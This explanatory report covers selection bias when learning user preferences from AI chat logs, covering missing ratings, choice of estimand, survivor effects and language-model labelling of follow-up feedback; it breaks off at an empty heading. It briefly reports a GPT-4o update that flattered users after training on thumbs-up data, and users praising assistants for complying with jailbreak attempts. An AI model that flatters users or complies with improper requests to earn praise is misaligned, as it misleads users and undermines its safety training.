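# Selection bias when learning user preferences from chat logs

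## What a chat log records and what it leaves out

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases in a dataset differ systematically from the cases an analyst wants to describe. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude risk this error because they learn what users like partly from chat logs. Many users leave after one answer, and most of those who stay never give an opinion. The recorded opinions therefore come from a small group, which may be happier or unhappier than other users.

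A chat log holds the user's messages and the assistant's replies in order, plus some technical details. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a public log of about a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers offered free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to share their transcripts. Each conversation comes with timestamps, the model that wrote the replies, the user's country and state, browser and language settings, and a scrambled form of the user's IP address. Users needed no account, so researchers can only guess which conversations belong to the same person. A company's own log may also hold ratings and actions such as copying a reply.

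In this report, the logging policy is the assistant and settings that produced the replies in the log. A follow-up is the user's next message after a reply.

A chat log records the request, the reply and sometimes a follow-up, but not how satisfied the user was. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering assistants toward individual users' preferences, treats satisfaction as a hidden quantity R(y, x), the value a user places on reply y to request x, which only the user can judge. It assumes that users who send corrective follow-ups are, on average, pushing the assistant toward a reply they would like better. This is plausible, but it covers only the users who send corrections.

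### Reward models and the appeal of logs

Developers often use preferences to train an assistant through a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a reply and estimates, as a number, how much users would like the reply. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two stages. The developer first fits the reward model to data about which replies people preferred. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers often add a penalty that limits how far the assistant moves from its starting version. If the reward model has learned the preferences of an unusual group of users, the second stage trains the assistant to please that group.

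Preference data can come from paid annotators who compare replies, but this is expensive, and the annotators are judging answers to someone else's questions. Chat logs come from people working on real tasks. Some of them give explicit feedback, which is a deliberate judgement such as a thumbs-up or a star rating. Far more leave implicit feedback, which is behaviour that an analyst uses to infer how satisfied the user was, such as copying an answer or rephrasing the question. Wang and colleagues point out that users must interrupt what they are doing to give explicit feedback, while implicit feedback accumulates without extra effort from anyone.

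Developers already use such data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI initially thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Selection bias need not have contributed, since users of every kind might give flattery a thumbs-up, and even a complete set of ratings would then reward it.

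### Three filters between satisfaction and the log

A chat log records a user's satisfaction only if the user arrives with a task, the conversation continues, and some turn in it yields feedback.

Different products attract different people. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot with a later, larger release of WildChat. Even among the least active users in each group, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. WildChat's mix of tasks and subjects most resembled that of the heaviest Copilot users, so a reward model fitted to WildChat would mostly learn from enthusiasts.

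The mix of users and tasks also changes over time. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot tasks over six months of 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users had barely changed their habits, but new users had arrived with different ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that early adopters were disproportionately male, that the gender gap later narrowed dramatically, and that the share of non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70%. A team that compares ratings from one year to the next is therefore partly comparing different users doing different tasks.

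A chat log contains a follow-up message only if the user writes again. About 41% of the original WildChat conversations have more than one turn. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that about a third of conversations with a coding assistant inside Google stopped after a single user message. Some of those users presumably had their answer and others gave up, but the transcript looks the same in both cases. Developers who did not return to the assistant in the following weeks had tended to write more negative messages beforehand, although the correlation was weak (0.15).

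Users give no feedback on most turns. In Nam and colleagues' study, 372 Google developers produced about 36,000 turns and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. When the researchers used a language model to classify the sentiment of the developers' messages, they found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, and negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive feedback was rare in users' follow-up messages in two public chat logs.

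Users therefore usually don't comment on a reply, whether it is good or bad. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 annotate 100,000 English WildChat conversations. It found some failure in about 62,600 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Part of that figure reflects the continuation filter, since 63% of the conversations had a single turn and so no later message where the user could complain. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also replaced the old replies with ones from newer models and found fewer failures, still mostly invisible. But that test used only single-turn conversations, so most failures would have been invisible whatever users thought of the replies.

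Analysts just as often mistake silence after a good reply for dissatisfaction. Wang and colleagues write the observed signal as a product, Y = Y\* × T, where Y\* is 1 if the user liked the reply and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it. A user copies a reply only when both are 1. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good reply in open-ended conversation, so an analyst who counts every uncopied reply as a failure will conclude that the assistant is bad at conversation.

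The assistant that produced the logs, known as the logging policy, affects both how satisfied users are and whether they continue the conversation or leave feedback. An assistant that ends every answer with a question will collect more follow-ups than one that answers fully and stops, whichever users prefer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, suggests that as models get more capable, users may send fewer ratings prompted by basic failures, which leaves other kinds of conversation over-represented among the rated ones.

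### How 80% satisfaction becomes 44% approval

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies and 800 of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate the reply 2% of the time, dissatisfied users rate it 10% of the time, and everyone who rates is honest.

| | Replies | Share rated | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfied | 800 | 2% | 16 thumbs-up |
| User dissatisfied | 200 | 10% | 20 thumbs-down |

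The log contains 36 ratings, of which 16 are positive. Approval in the log is 16/36, or 44%, where the truth is 80%.

A response propensity is the probability that a given interaction yields feedback. The odds of satisfaction among the ratings equal the true odds multiplied by the response propensity of satisfied interactions divided by that of dissatisfied ones. Here the true odds are 800 to 200, or 4, so the odds among the ratings are 4 × (2%/10%) = 0.8, which is 16 thumbs-up to 20 thumbs-down. The size of the distortion depends only on the ratio of the propensities. If a redesigned button doubled both, to 4% and 20%, the log would hold 32 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, and approval would still be 44%.

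Collecting more conversations does not close the gap of 36 points either. With 36 ratings, the usual 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so an analyst would report a range of 28% to 61%. With a million replies and 36,000 ratings, the margin shrinks to about half a point, and the analyst would report 44%. The margin of error measures how far the result would move if the same process produced another batch of ratings. Every batch leaves out the people who don't rate, so more ratings only give a more precise estimate of satisfaction among the people who do.

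Approval in raw feedback may differ greatly from a deployed system's true quality. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a system with 34% approval in its raw feedback and an estimated true quality of 83%. They put typical feedback rates at 0.5% to 5% of interactions.

Ratings can also be mostly positive. In the sample of more than 560,000 Claude ratings behind *Who's in Charge?*, 79.8% were thumbs-up, and the monthly share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. If dissatisfied users were five times as likely to rate, as in the example, the true satisfaction rate would be about 95%. If satisfied users were twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, it would be about 66%. The rise could reflect better replies or a change in which users rate.

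### Three kinds of missing feedback

Whether an analyst can correct the bias from missing feedback depends on why the feedback is missing, and statisticians distinguish three cases. Here Y is whether a reply satisfied the user, R is whether the user rated it, and X is everything the log records about the conversation.

Feedback is *missing completely at random* when R has nothing to do with either Y or X. This would happen if a product showed a rating box after a randomly chosen 1% of replies and every user who saw the box answered it. The ratings would then be a fair sample, and their plain average would differ from the true average only by chance.

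Feedback is *missing at random* when R depends only on things in X, or P(R | Y, X) = P(R | X). Despite the name, the missing ratings can follow a strong pattern, as long as it depends only on what the log records. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 replies, 4,000 to coding requests and 6,000 to writing requests. Users are satisfied with 65% of the coding replies and 90% of the writing replies, which makes 80% overall. They rate 5% of the coding replies and 1% of the writing replies, whether or not they are satisfied. The log then holds 200 coding ratings (130 positive) and 60 writing ratings (54 positive), so the pooled approval rate is 71%. The approval rate within each task is still correct, so an analyst can recover the 80% figure by weighting each rate by its task's share of all replies.

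Feedback is *missing not at random* when R still depends on Y after accounting for everything in X. The 44% example fits this definition if dissatisfied users rate more often than satisfied users with the same kind of request and transcript. Weighting by task cannot correct this bias, because the ratings within each task are also skewed.

Whether feedback is missing at random depends partly on what the log records. Suppose phone users are less satisfied than desktop users and rate less often, and only device type affects whether someone rates. The feedback is missing at random if the log includes device type, but missing not at random if an engineer deletes that column, even though users behave the same way in both cases.

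### Noise and confounding are different problems

Noise is error with no consistent direction. For example, two equally pleased users may give a reply three stars and five stars because one rates more harshly. These differences average out over many ratings, so a bigger log reduces the effect of noise. This is probably why people expect a bigger log to fix selection bias too.

Confounding arises when a third factor influences both the thing an analyst is comparing and the outcome. If a product sends hard questions to its strongest model, that model may get lower satisfaction ratings than a weaker one that handles the easy questions, even if every user rates every reply. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment ran to about ten turns and neutral ones to about four, and confounding may explain the difference. Long conversations may annoy people, but a bug that is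 hard to fix would also produce both the length and the annoyance. Selection bias can distort a single average even when nothing is being compared, and a log can easily have both problems.

### Why a good fit proves little

The estimand is the exact quantity to be estimated, which here is the share of all replies that satisfied the user. It is *identified* if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data, together with the stated assumptions, would allow only one value for it. An analyst has to check this before choosing a method or considering sample size.

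In the example, the log supplies two numbers per 1,000 replies: 16 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Three quantities produced them, namely the share of satisfying replies and the two response rates. Many combinations fit:

| Replies that satisfy | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 10% | 16 | 20 |
| 44.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 16 | 20 |
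| 20% | 8% | 2.5% | 16 | 20 |

The assistant is good in the top row and very bad in the bottom row, but the expected log is the same. Morandi and Viswanathan make the same point about ratings within a single topic, where two equations with three unknowns have infinitely many solutions. An analyst who assumes that feedback is missing at random within topics is choosing the middle row, where the two rates are equal, and gets a unique answer that may be wrong.

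The analyst also can't choose between the rows by checking which model predicts the ratings best, since all of them predict the same ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan encountered this problem in a simulation. They started with a fully labelled dataset, so they knew the true quality was 62%, then hid most of the data and skewed what remained. A model that assumed equal response rates within each topic estimated 36%, and a model that also used rough prior knowledge of how often pleased and displeased users respond estimated 55%. The two models were nearly tied on a standard test of how well they predict held-out feedback counts.

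Testing a model on held-out ratings checks it only against people who rated, so it cannot settle a dispute about people who did not. To do that, an analyst needs a defensible assumption about response rates, new data from a random sample of silent users persuaded to say what they thought, or a variable that affects whether people respond but not how satisfied they are. The economist James Heckman's correction usually relies on such a variable.

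## Choosing the quantity to estimate

"What users prefer" can mean several averages, and two of them can rank the same pair of assistants in opposite orders. An analyst therefore has to choose which average to estimate before choosing a method, and the right one depends on the decision the estimate will inform.

### Four averages and the decisions they serve

| Average satisfaction over | What it measures | A decision it serves |
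|---|---|---|
| All replies | How often a reply satisfies the user | Which kinds of request to improve first |
| Users who stay | How satisfied current users are | Whether to change a feature that only current users see |
| Everyone who first tried the product | How well the assistant serves a person who turns up | Which of two deployed assistants newcomers should get |
| Users of an assistant not yet deployed | How satisfied people would be with a replacement | Whether to launch the replacement |

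An average over all replies counts a heavy user many times. Suppose 900 people send one request each and like 60% of the replies, while 100 others send 20 each and like 90%. The assistant satisfies 2,340 of 2,900 requests, or 81%. If each person counts once, average satisfaction is 63%. Morandi and Viswanathan aim for an average over interactions, which suits a team deciding what to fix first, because a bad answer on a common topic affects more requests. A team that wants to know how the assistant treats a typical person should count each person once.

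The people who use a product today also differ from the people who have tried it, because some kinds of user leave faster. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a recommendation system that new users of each type join at a steady rate. The number of users of each type levels off when departures equal arrivals, at the number of arrivals per period divided by the fraction who leave per period. If 100 patient and 100 impatient users join each month, and 5% of the patient and 20% of the impatient users leave each month, the product eventually has 2,000 patient users and 500 impatient ones, so impatient users make up a fifth of current users even though they are half of those who join.

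The table's last row concerns the target policy, the assistant whose performance the analyst wants to estimate from another assistant's log. The log contains none of the target's conversations, so the analyst has to make assumptions about how users would have reacted to its replies. The analyst also has to say which users the estimate covers. The simplest choice is the people who used the old assistant, but if the new one is better at coding, it may attract more programmers, and then satisfaction after launch may not match the estimate.

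### How the worse assistant can score higher

Suppose a company randomly assigns new users to two assistants, A and B. Each assistant serves 600 patient users, who stay whatever happens, and 400 impatient users, who may leave if the assistant's answer disappoints them. The company then surveys everyone who stayed, and they all respond honestly.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient users satisfied | 420 of 600 | 432 of 600 |
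| Impatient users satisfied | 120 of 400 | 240 of 400 |
| Dissatisfied impatient users who leave | 280 of 280 | 80 of 160 |
| Users who stay | 720 | 920 |
| Satisfaction among users who stay | 540/720 = 75% | 672/920 = 73% |
| Satisfaction among all users | 540/1,000 = 54% | 672/1,000 = 67% |

B does better with both patient and impatient users and keeps more of them, but A scores higher in the survey. All 280 of A's dissatisfied impatient users left and so didn't answer, while 80 of B's stayed and their answers lowered its score. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* describes the same problem in medicine, where a treatment may score worse on quality of life because it keeps more patients alive.

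Both survey figures are correct for the people they describe. A manager who wants to know how happy A's remaining users are should use 75%. A company choosing an assistant for newcomers should compare 54% with 67%, and it would make the wrong choice if it used the survey. A reward model trained on the survey answers could also wrongly score A's replies slightly above B's.

### The causal diagram

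A causal diagram shows variables as points and draws an arrow from each cause to its effect. A simple diagram for a chat has six variables, with these arrows:

- The task affects the reply, how satisfied the user is, and whether the user stays, since some tasks need only one answer.
- The reply affects satisfaction. It can also affect staying directly, for example by ending with a question.
- The user's patience affects both satisfaction and staying.
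- Satisfaction affects staying and feedback.
- Staying affects feedback, because a user who has gone cannot answer a later survey.

Staying is a *collider*, meaning a variable that two or more others affect. When an analyst keeps only cases with a particular value of a collider, its causes can become related even if they were unrelated before. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Collider scope* with two coins and a bell that rings if either coin lands heads. The coins don't affect each other, but when the bell rings, tails on one coin means the other must be heads, while heads on one leaves the other equally likely to be heads or tails.

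Patience and the assigned assistant behave like the coins. Random assignment made them unrelated, so 60% of the users assigned to each assistant are patient. Among users who stay, 83% of A's and 65% of B's are patient, because a user who stays despite getting the worse assistant is more likely to be patient. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) applies the same reasoning to participants who drop out of medical studies. The paper stresses that randomised trials can also have this bias, because people drop out after randomisation.

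Looking only at users who stay can even reverse a relationship. Among all of A's users, 70% of patient users and 30% of impatient users are satisfied. Among those who stay, the figures are 70% and 100%, because every dissatisfied impatient user has left.

An analyst can sometimes fix collider bias by adjusting for the other cause of leaving. *Rethinking animal attrition in preclinical research* simulates stroke experiments in which animals drop out because of a drug's side effects or because their initial stroke was large. A useless drug then looks beneficial, but adjusting for initial stroke size brings the estimated effect close to zero. This kind of adjustment would not correct the comparison of A and B. If the company knew who was patient and reweighted the remaining users to the original 60% patient and 40% impatient, A would score 82% and B 73%, which is further from the truth than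 the raw survey. Impatient users left because they were dissatisfied, and dissatisfaction is what the survey was meant to measure.

Collider bias can also be small. Munafò and colleagues simulated studies with about 500,000 participants drawn from a population of nine million, in which a genetic score was unrelated to the outcome. Even with the strongest selection they tried, the false association averaged less than 0.01 standard deviations. But the samples were so large that in some settings none of 100 confidence intervals included the true value of zero. In a large chat log, a trivial difference between assistants could likewise look certain.

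Selection can also mislead without a collider, as *Invited Commentary* (2017) explains. If the company surveyed only patient users, it would find a gap of two percentage points between A and B, compared with 13 among all users. The assistant has no effect on who is patient, and the two-point gap is correct for patient users, but it is a poor estimate of the gap among other users.

### Leaving as an outcome

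Clinical researchers have to decide what to do about patients who stop taking a drug or die during a trial. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) explains guidance under which researchers define the estimand, the quantity to estimate, by specifying five things in advance: the population, the treatments, the outcome for each person, the summary that compares the groups, and a rule for events after the start that change what the outcome means or prevent it from occurring. Regulators in Europe, the United States and several other places now require drug applications to include estimands. A chat comparison needs the same five things. The population might be everyone who opened the product in March, and the event that needs a rule is a user leaving.

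One rule is to treat leaving as its own outcome. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes an experiment on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching platform, that tested whether different recommendations would keep more users. The main outcome was whether a person who had been active before the test failed to return during it. A company's activity records show this for every user, including those who never give feedback.

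Measuring how many users leave can also change the assessment of a product. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* that a change to a streaming service may look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet lower total value because more users leave.

A user who leaves also misses the good replies they would have received later. In Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues' *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022), dissatisfied users may leave for good, so the recommendations affect how long people stay as well as how much they like each item. Suppose each reply satisfies the user with probability p, and each unsatisfying reply has a 50% chance of making the user leave. The chance of leaving after any reply is then (1 − p)/2, so the average user receives 2/(1 − p) replies and is satisfied by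 2p/(1 − p) of them. Raising p from 80% to 90%, an increase of one eighth, raises the average number of satisfying replies from 8 to 18.

An analyst can instead combine leaving and satisfaction in a single score by giving everyone who leaves the same fixed value. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) notes that this produces a well-defined causal effect, but one that mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the outcome. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning researchers often set this value to a penalty such as −10 or −100, and that its size can greatly affect the result.

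Counting every departure as a failure gives 54% for A and 67% for B. These match the true figures only because everyone who left in this example was dissatisfied. In a real log, this rule would also count a failure when someone left because they had their answer, so a concise assistant might score lower than one that keeps people talking.

### Leaving as a gap in the record

The alternative is to treat leaving as hiding the user's later satisfaction, and to estimate how satisfied the user would have been if they had stayed. Wang, Xu and colleagues take this approach and estimate the average outcome under the target policy if nobody's record had been cut short.

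What would have happened if a user had stayed is a sensible estimand only if the analyst can say what would have kept them there. Kahan and colleagues make this point about patients who stop taking a drug because it gives them headaches. A patient who continues by taking a painkiller may do better or worse than one who continues on a lower dose, so "if they had continued" is ambiguous until the analyst specifies how.

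Some departures from a chat meet this condition easily. If a user ran out of free messages, the company can run an experiment to find out what would have happened with a higher limit. But if a user left in irritation, how they would have judged the next reply depends on what would have persuaded them to stay. A user whom the company pays to continue may judge it differently from one who continues because the last reply was better.

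### When later satisfaction does not exist

A user who leaves after the third reply has an opinion of that reply, even if the log doesn't record it, and a researcher could in principle ask them for it. But they have no opinion of a fifth reply, because the assistant never wrote one.

*Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) describes the same distinction in medicine. An outcome is *censored* if it exists but nobody recorded it, and *truncated by death* if it is undefined. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, discusses a trial of a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The trial was meant to measure quality of life after two years, but many patients died before then. Rubin argues that their quality of life at two years is undefined, and that filling in a number means making a value judgement about death.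 He also gives two examples in which nobody dies, the final test scores of students who drop out of school and the wages of people without jobs.

*Longitudinal Data with Follow-up Truncated by Death* (Kurland, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) shows what can happen when a model fills in undefined values. In its example, four people take a yearly memory and reasoning test, scored from 0 to 100, starting at age 70. One scores 65, 50 and 35 and then dies. Extending this person's trend to age 75 gives a score of −10, which is impossible. With the filled-in scores, the group averages 54.5 at age 75, while the two people still alive average 82.

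Averaging only the living can also mislead. The four people average about 81 at age 70, and the two survivors average 82 at age 75, although nobody's score has gone up. A company that plots average satisfaction against the number of turns could see a similar rise as unhappy users leave, even if every individual is becoming less satisfied.

Statisticians disagree about whether to fill in patients' missing values after death. *Linear Increments with Non-monotone Missing Data and Measurement Error* reports that some defend the practice as fairer to a treatment that keeps very ill patients alive. Kurland and others consider it generally inappropriate unless death is unrelated to the outcome. The case for filling in values is probably stronger for chat logs, since a user who closes a chat could have continued, but it is weak when the user had finished the task and had nothing left to ask.

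### Users who would stay under either assistant

An analyst may still want to compare assistants A and B late in a conversation, say on the fifth reply. Comparing everyone who got that far mixes differences in the quality of the replies with differences in who stayed. One solution is to compare the assistants only for people who would have reached the fifth reply with either one.

Let S(A) be 1 if a user would stay with assistant A and 0 if they would leave, and define S(B) in the same way. There are four kinds of user:

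| | Would stay with B | Would leave B |
|---|---|---|
| **Would stay with A** | Stays with either | Stays only with A |
| **Would leave A** | Stays only with B | Leaves both |

According to *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016), James Robins proposed in 1986 to estimate effects among people who would survive under either treatment. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin later developed the general method, *principal stratification*, and such groups became known as principal strata. *Principal Stratification*, a set of lecture slides, explains that these strata are useful because treatment cannot change which stratum a person belongs to, and any comparison of treatments within a stratum is a causal effect.

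If Y(A) and Y(B) record whether a user would be satisfied with each assistant's fifth reply, the quantity to estimate is the average of Y(B) − Y(A) among users with S(A) = S(B) = 1. Medical statisticians call this the survivor average causal effect.

Rubin uses an invented trial to show how far the effect among patients who would live either way can differ from a comparison of survivors. In the trial, 20% of patients would live with or without the drug, and their quality of life would be 900 with it and 700 without. Another 40% would live only with the drug and score 600, 20% would live only without it and score 800, and the remaining 20% would die either way. The drug therefore raises survival from 40% to 60% and adds 200 points for the patients who would live either way, the only group with a score in both cases. But survivors who took the drug average 700 and survivors who did not average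 750, so the drug appears to reduce quality of life when only survivors are compared.

Nobody can see which stratum a user belongs to, because each user meets only one assistant. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that a randomised experiment shows how many people survive under each treatment, but not how many would survive under both. In the example, 120 of the 400 impatient users would stay with A and 320 would stay with B, so between 40 and 120 would stay with either. Including the 600 patient users brings the total to between 640 and 720, and the survey does not establish which assistant serves these people better.

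To narrow this down, Rubin recommends using facts recorded before treatment that predict both survival and the outcome. For a chat product, these might include how often a person gave up on earlier conversations. Facts recorded after treatment do not help in the same way, because the assistant may already have affected them.

Comparing the people who stayed is reasonable when the choice of assistant has no effect on who stays. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* discusses the SCORAD trial, where the treatments did not aim to prolong life and survival did not differ significantly between groups. However, equal retention does not prove that the condition holds, because one assistant might lose programmers while the other loses the same number of novelists.

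The stratum also changes during a conversation. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) warns that the group of people who would survive under either treatment may differ from one follow-up to the next. More users would reach a third reply with both assistants than a tenth. If B's advantage grows between those points, its later replies may be better, or B may suit the remaining users better.

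This estimand can help a team improve replies late in long conversations, but it is a poor basis for choosing which assistant to launch. Kahan and colleagues give the example of a drug that helps the few patients who can tolerate it and causes severe side effects in everyone else. An analysis of only those who tolerate it would favour the drug. The same kind of analysis of A and B would exclude at least 200 impatient users who would leave A but stay with B.

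## Reading satisfaction from follow-up messages

Few users rate replies, but many show what they think of them in follow-up messages as they continue the task. A user who writes "no, I asked for Python" is clearly dissatisfied with the last reply. Researchers have therefore tried to turn follow-ups into preference labels, usually by having a language model judge what each one implies about the reply before it.

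### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sort this feedback into five categories. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, and 77 of these contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback.

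| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again in other words | "By house, I mean apartments" | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and explains how to fix it | "No, I wanted a table" | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Points out an error and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have included | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
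| Positive feedback | Thanks or praises the assistant | "Thank you" | 9 |

The first four categories count as negative, although a request for clarification is only mildly so because it suggests that the reply was on the right track. Praise is rare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to users having little to gain from thanking an assistant, whereas correcting it may get them a better answer.

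The researchers adapted these categories from an earlier scheme that also included "ignore and continue", for users who carry on without mentioning an error. They dropped it because such messages contain no feedback, and nobody can recognise one without knowing that the reply was wrong. This makes sense for a study of feedback, but it leaves out dissatisfied users who don't mention the problem.

### How a language model labels follow-ups

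Don-Yehiya and colleagues labeled conversations automatically by giving a language model a description of the five categories and asking it to copy out each passage of feedback and name its category. A script then discarded any answer whose passage did not appear in a user's message or whose category was not one of the five.

The detailed categories were necessary. When the researchers instead asked the model to find any text that revealed satisfaction and score it from 1 to 5, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the feedback they had found by hand. It often picked the user's original request, which came before there was any reply to judge.

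With the categories, the model returned 134 passages, of which 58 matched. Its *precision* (the share of its detections that were right) was 43%, and its *recall* (the share of real cases it found) was 58%. Some of the mistakes are debatable. For example, one user asked how the model worked, received a general answer, and then asked whether they could build one at home. The model labelled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator considered it a new question.

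The researchers then removed every conversation with only one user message, which left about 334,000 of the million, and ran the method on the rest. The model found about 174,000 pieces of feedback in 115,000 of these conversations, with roughly 15 negative cases for each positive one. The other 88% of the original collection yielded no feedback.

Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi tested this kind of labelling more thoroughly in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or neither, and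 0.60 for its exact category. People can therefore do this task fairly consistently, though they often disagree about the exact category.

The language model did much worse. Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It reached a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%, compared with 76% and 27% for the earlier prompt, so it still missed nearly two thirds of the feedback. Newer models probably do better, but an analyst should still check a sample of their labels by hand before trusting them.

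### Feedback later in a conversation

Liu and colleagues found that feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. In the LMSYS conversations, 58% of users' second messages contained feedback, compared with 96% of messages from the fifth onward. In WildChat the figures were 88% and 99%. Most of this feedback was negative.

These rates are higher than in typical LMSYS conversations, because the researchers reused the conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. Selection may also explain part of the increase. A user who gets a good answer to the first question has less reason to send a fifth message, so the people still writing are more likely to have an unsolved problem.

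The amount of feedback found in a log also depends on how feedback is defined. In Liu and colleagues' annotations, 165 of 179 WildChat follow-ups (92%) contain feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify WildChat messages, and its figures imply that about 38% of follow-ups contain feedback. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used another OpenAI model on 10,000 WildChat follow-ups and found negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%, for a total of 18%.

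The samples differ, and Liu and colleagues' is small, but much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Liu and colleagues treat a request to label a chart's axis as a sign that the first reply fell short. Peng and colleagues told their model to mark a follow-up question as neutral unless it clearly praised or criticised the reply. A company that changes its labelling prompt could therefore double or halve the number of complaints it records, even if users behave the same way.

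### Why perfect labels would not remove selection bias

Label error occurs when a classifier misreads what a user wrote. Better classifiers reduce this error but not selection bias.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 replies and 800 of them satisfy the user. Only 2% of the satisfied users write praise, while 40% of the dissatisfied users write a complaint.

| | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
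|---|---|---|---|
| What users thought | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| What users wrote | 16 | 80 | 17% |
| Labels from a classifier that misses 64% of both praise and complaints | 6 | 29 | 17% |
| Labels from a classifier that mistakes 10% of complaints for praise | 24 | 72 | 25% |

A perfect classifier would produce the figures in the second row, so the analyst would conclude that 17% of replies satisfied users when 80% did. The classifier that misses most of the feedback produces the same estimate, because it misses praise and complaints at the same rate. The classifier that mistakes some complaints for praise produces an estimate slightly closer to 80%, so correcting its mistakes would make the estimate worse.

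As with ratings, even perfect labels give the true share only if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to express an opinion.

Follow-up messages can leave many errors unmentioned. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which annotators marked 48 chatbot errors but only 11 pieces of user feedback. Even if every piece of feedback concerned a different error, users didn't comment on 37 of them, and a perfect classifier of user feedback would have missed those errors.

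The two problems also need different tests. An analyst can measure label error by having people read a sample of the logged messages, but even more careful reading cannot reveal what users who sent no follow-up thought.

### What users praise

Liu and colleagues found a reason to be careful about training a model to imitate praised replies. For each dataset, they sampled 1,000 user messages from each of three groups: requests whose replies drew praise, requests whose replies drew complaints, and random requests. They scored the messages with Perspective API, which estimates how toxic a text is.

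In both datasets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise the assistant for complying with improper requests. Some users were trying to "jailbreak" the model (get it to ignore its safety training) and used praise to encourage it to continue.

The researchers also scored the requests for quality from 0 to 1, using seven criteria such as whether a request is specific and whether it requires subject knowledge. In LMSYS, random requests averaged 0.31, those that drew complaints 0.23, and those that drew praise 0.18. Many of the praised LMSYS requests were jailbreak attempts.

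In WildChat, by contrast, praised requests had the highest average quality, at 0.33 compared with 0.31 for random ones. They were also far more likely to call for creativity (55% compared with 24%) and less likely to be specific or to require technical accuracy. Training a model on praise from WildChat would therefore give it more creative writing and less technical work than users' requests justify.

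The toxicity differences are small, and LMSYS comes from a site where people go to test models, so it probably contains more jailbreaks than an ordinary product's log. Liu and colleagues also used their automatic classifier to find the praise, and in one of their tests only about a quarter of the messages it labelled as praise were actually praise. But random labelling mistakes would usually shrink a difference between groups, so the true differences may be larger.

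More accurate labels would not fix this problem, because a user may sincerely thank the assistant for writing something harmful. Praise is then the correct label, but training on it will teach the model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback in these logs, because they made up less than 3% of replies and were about equally common whether users praised the assistant, complained or did neither.

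### Does training on complaints help?

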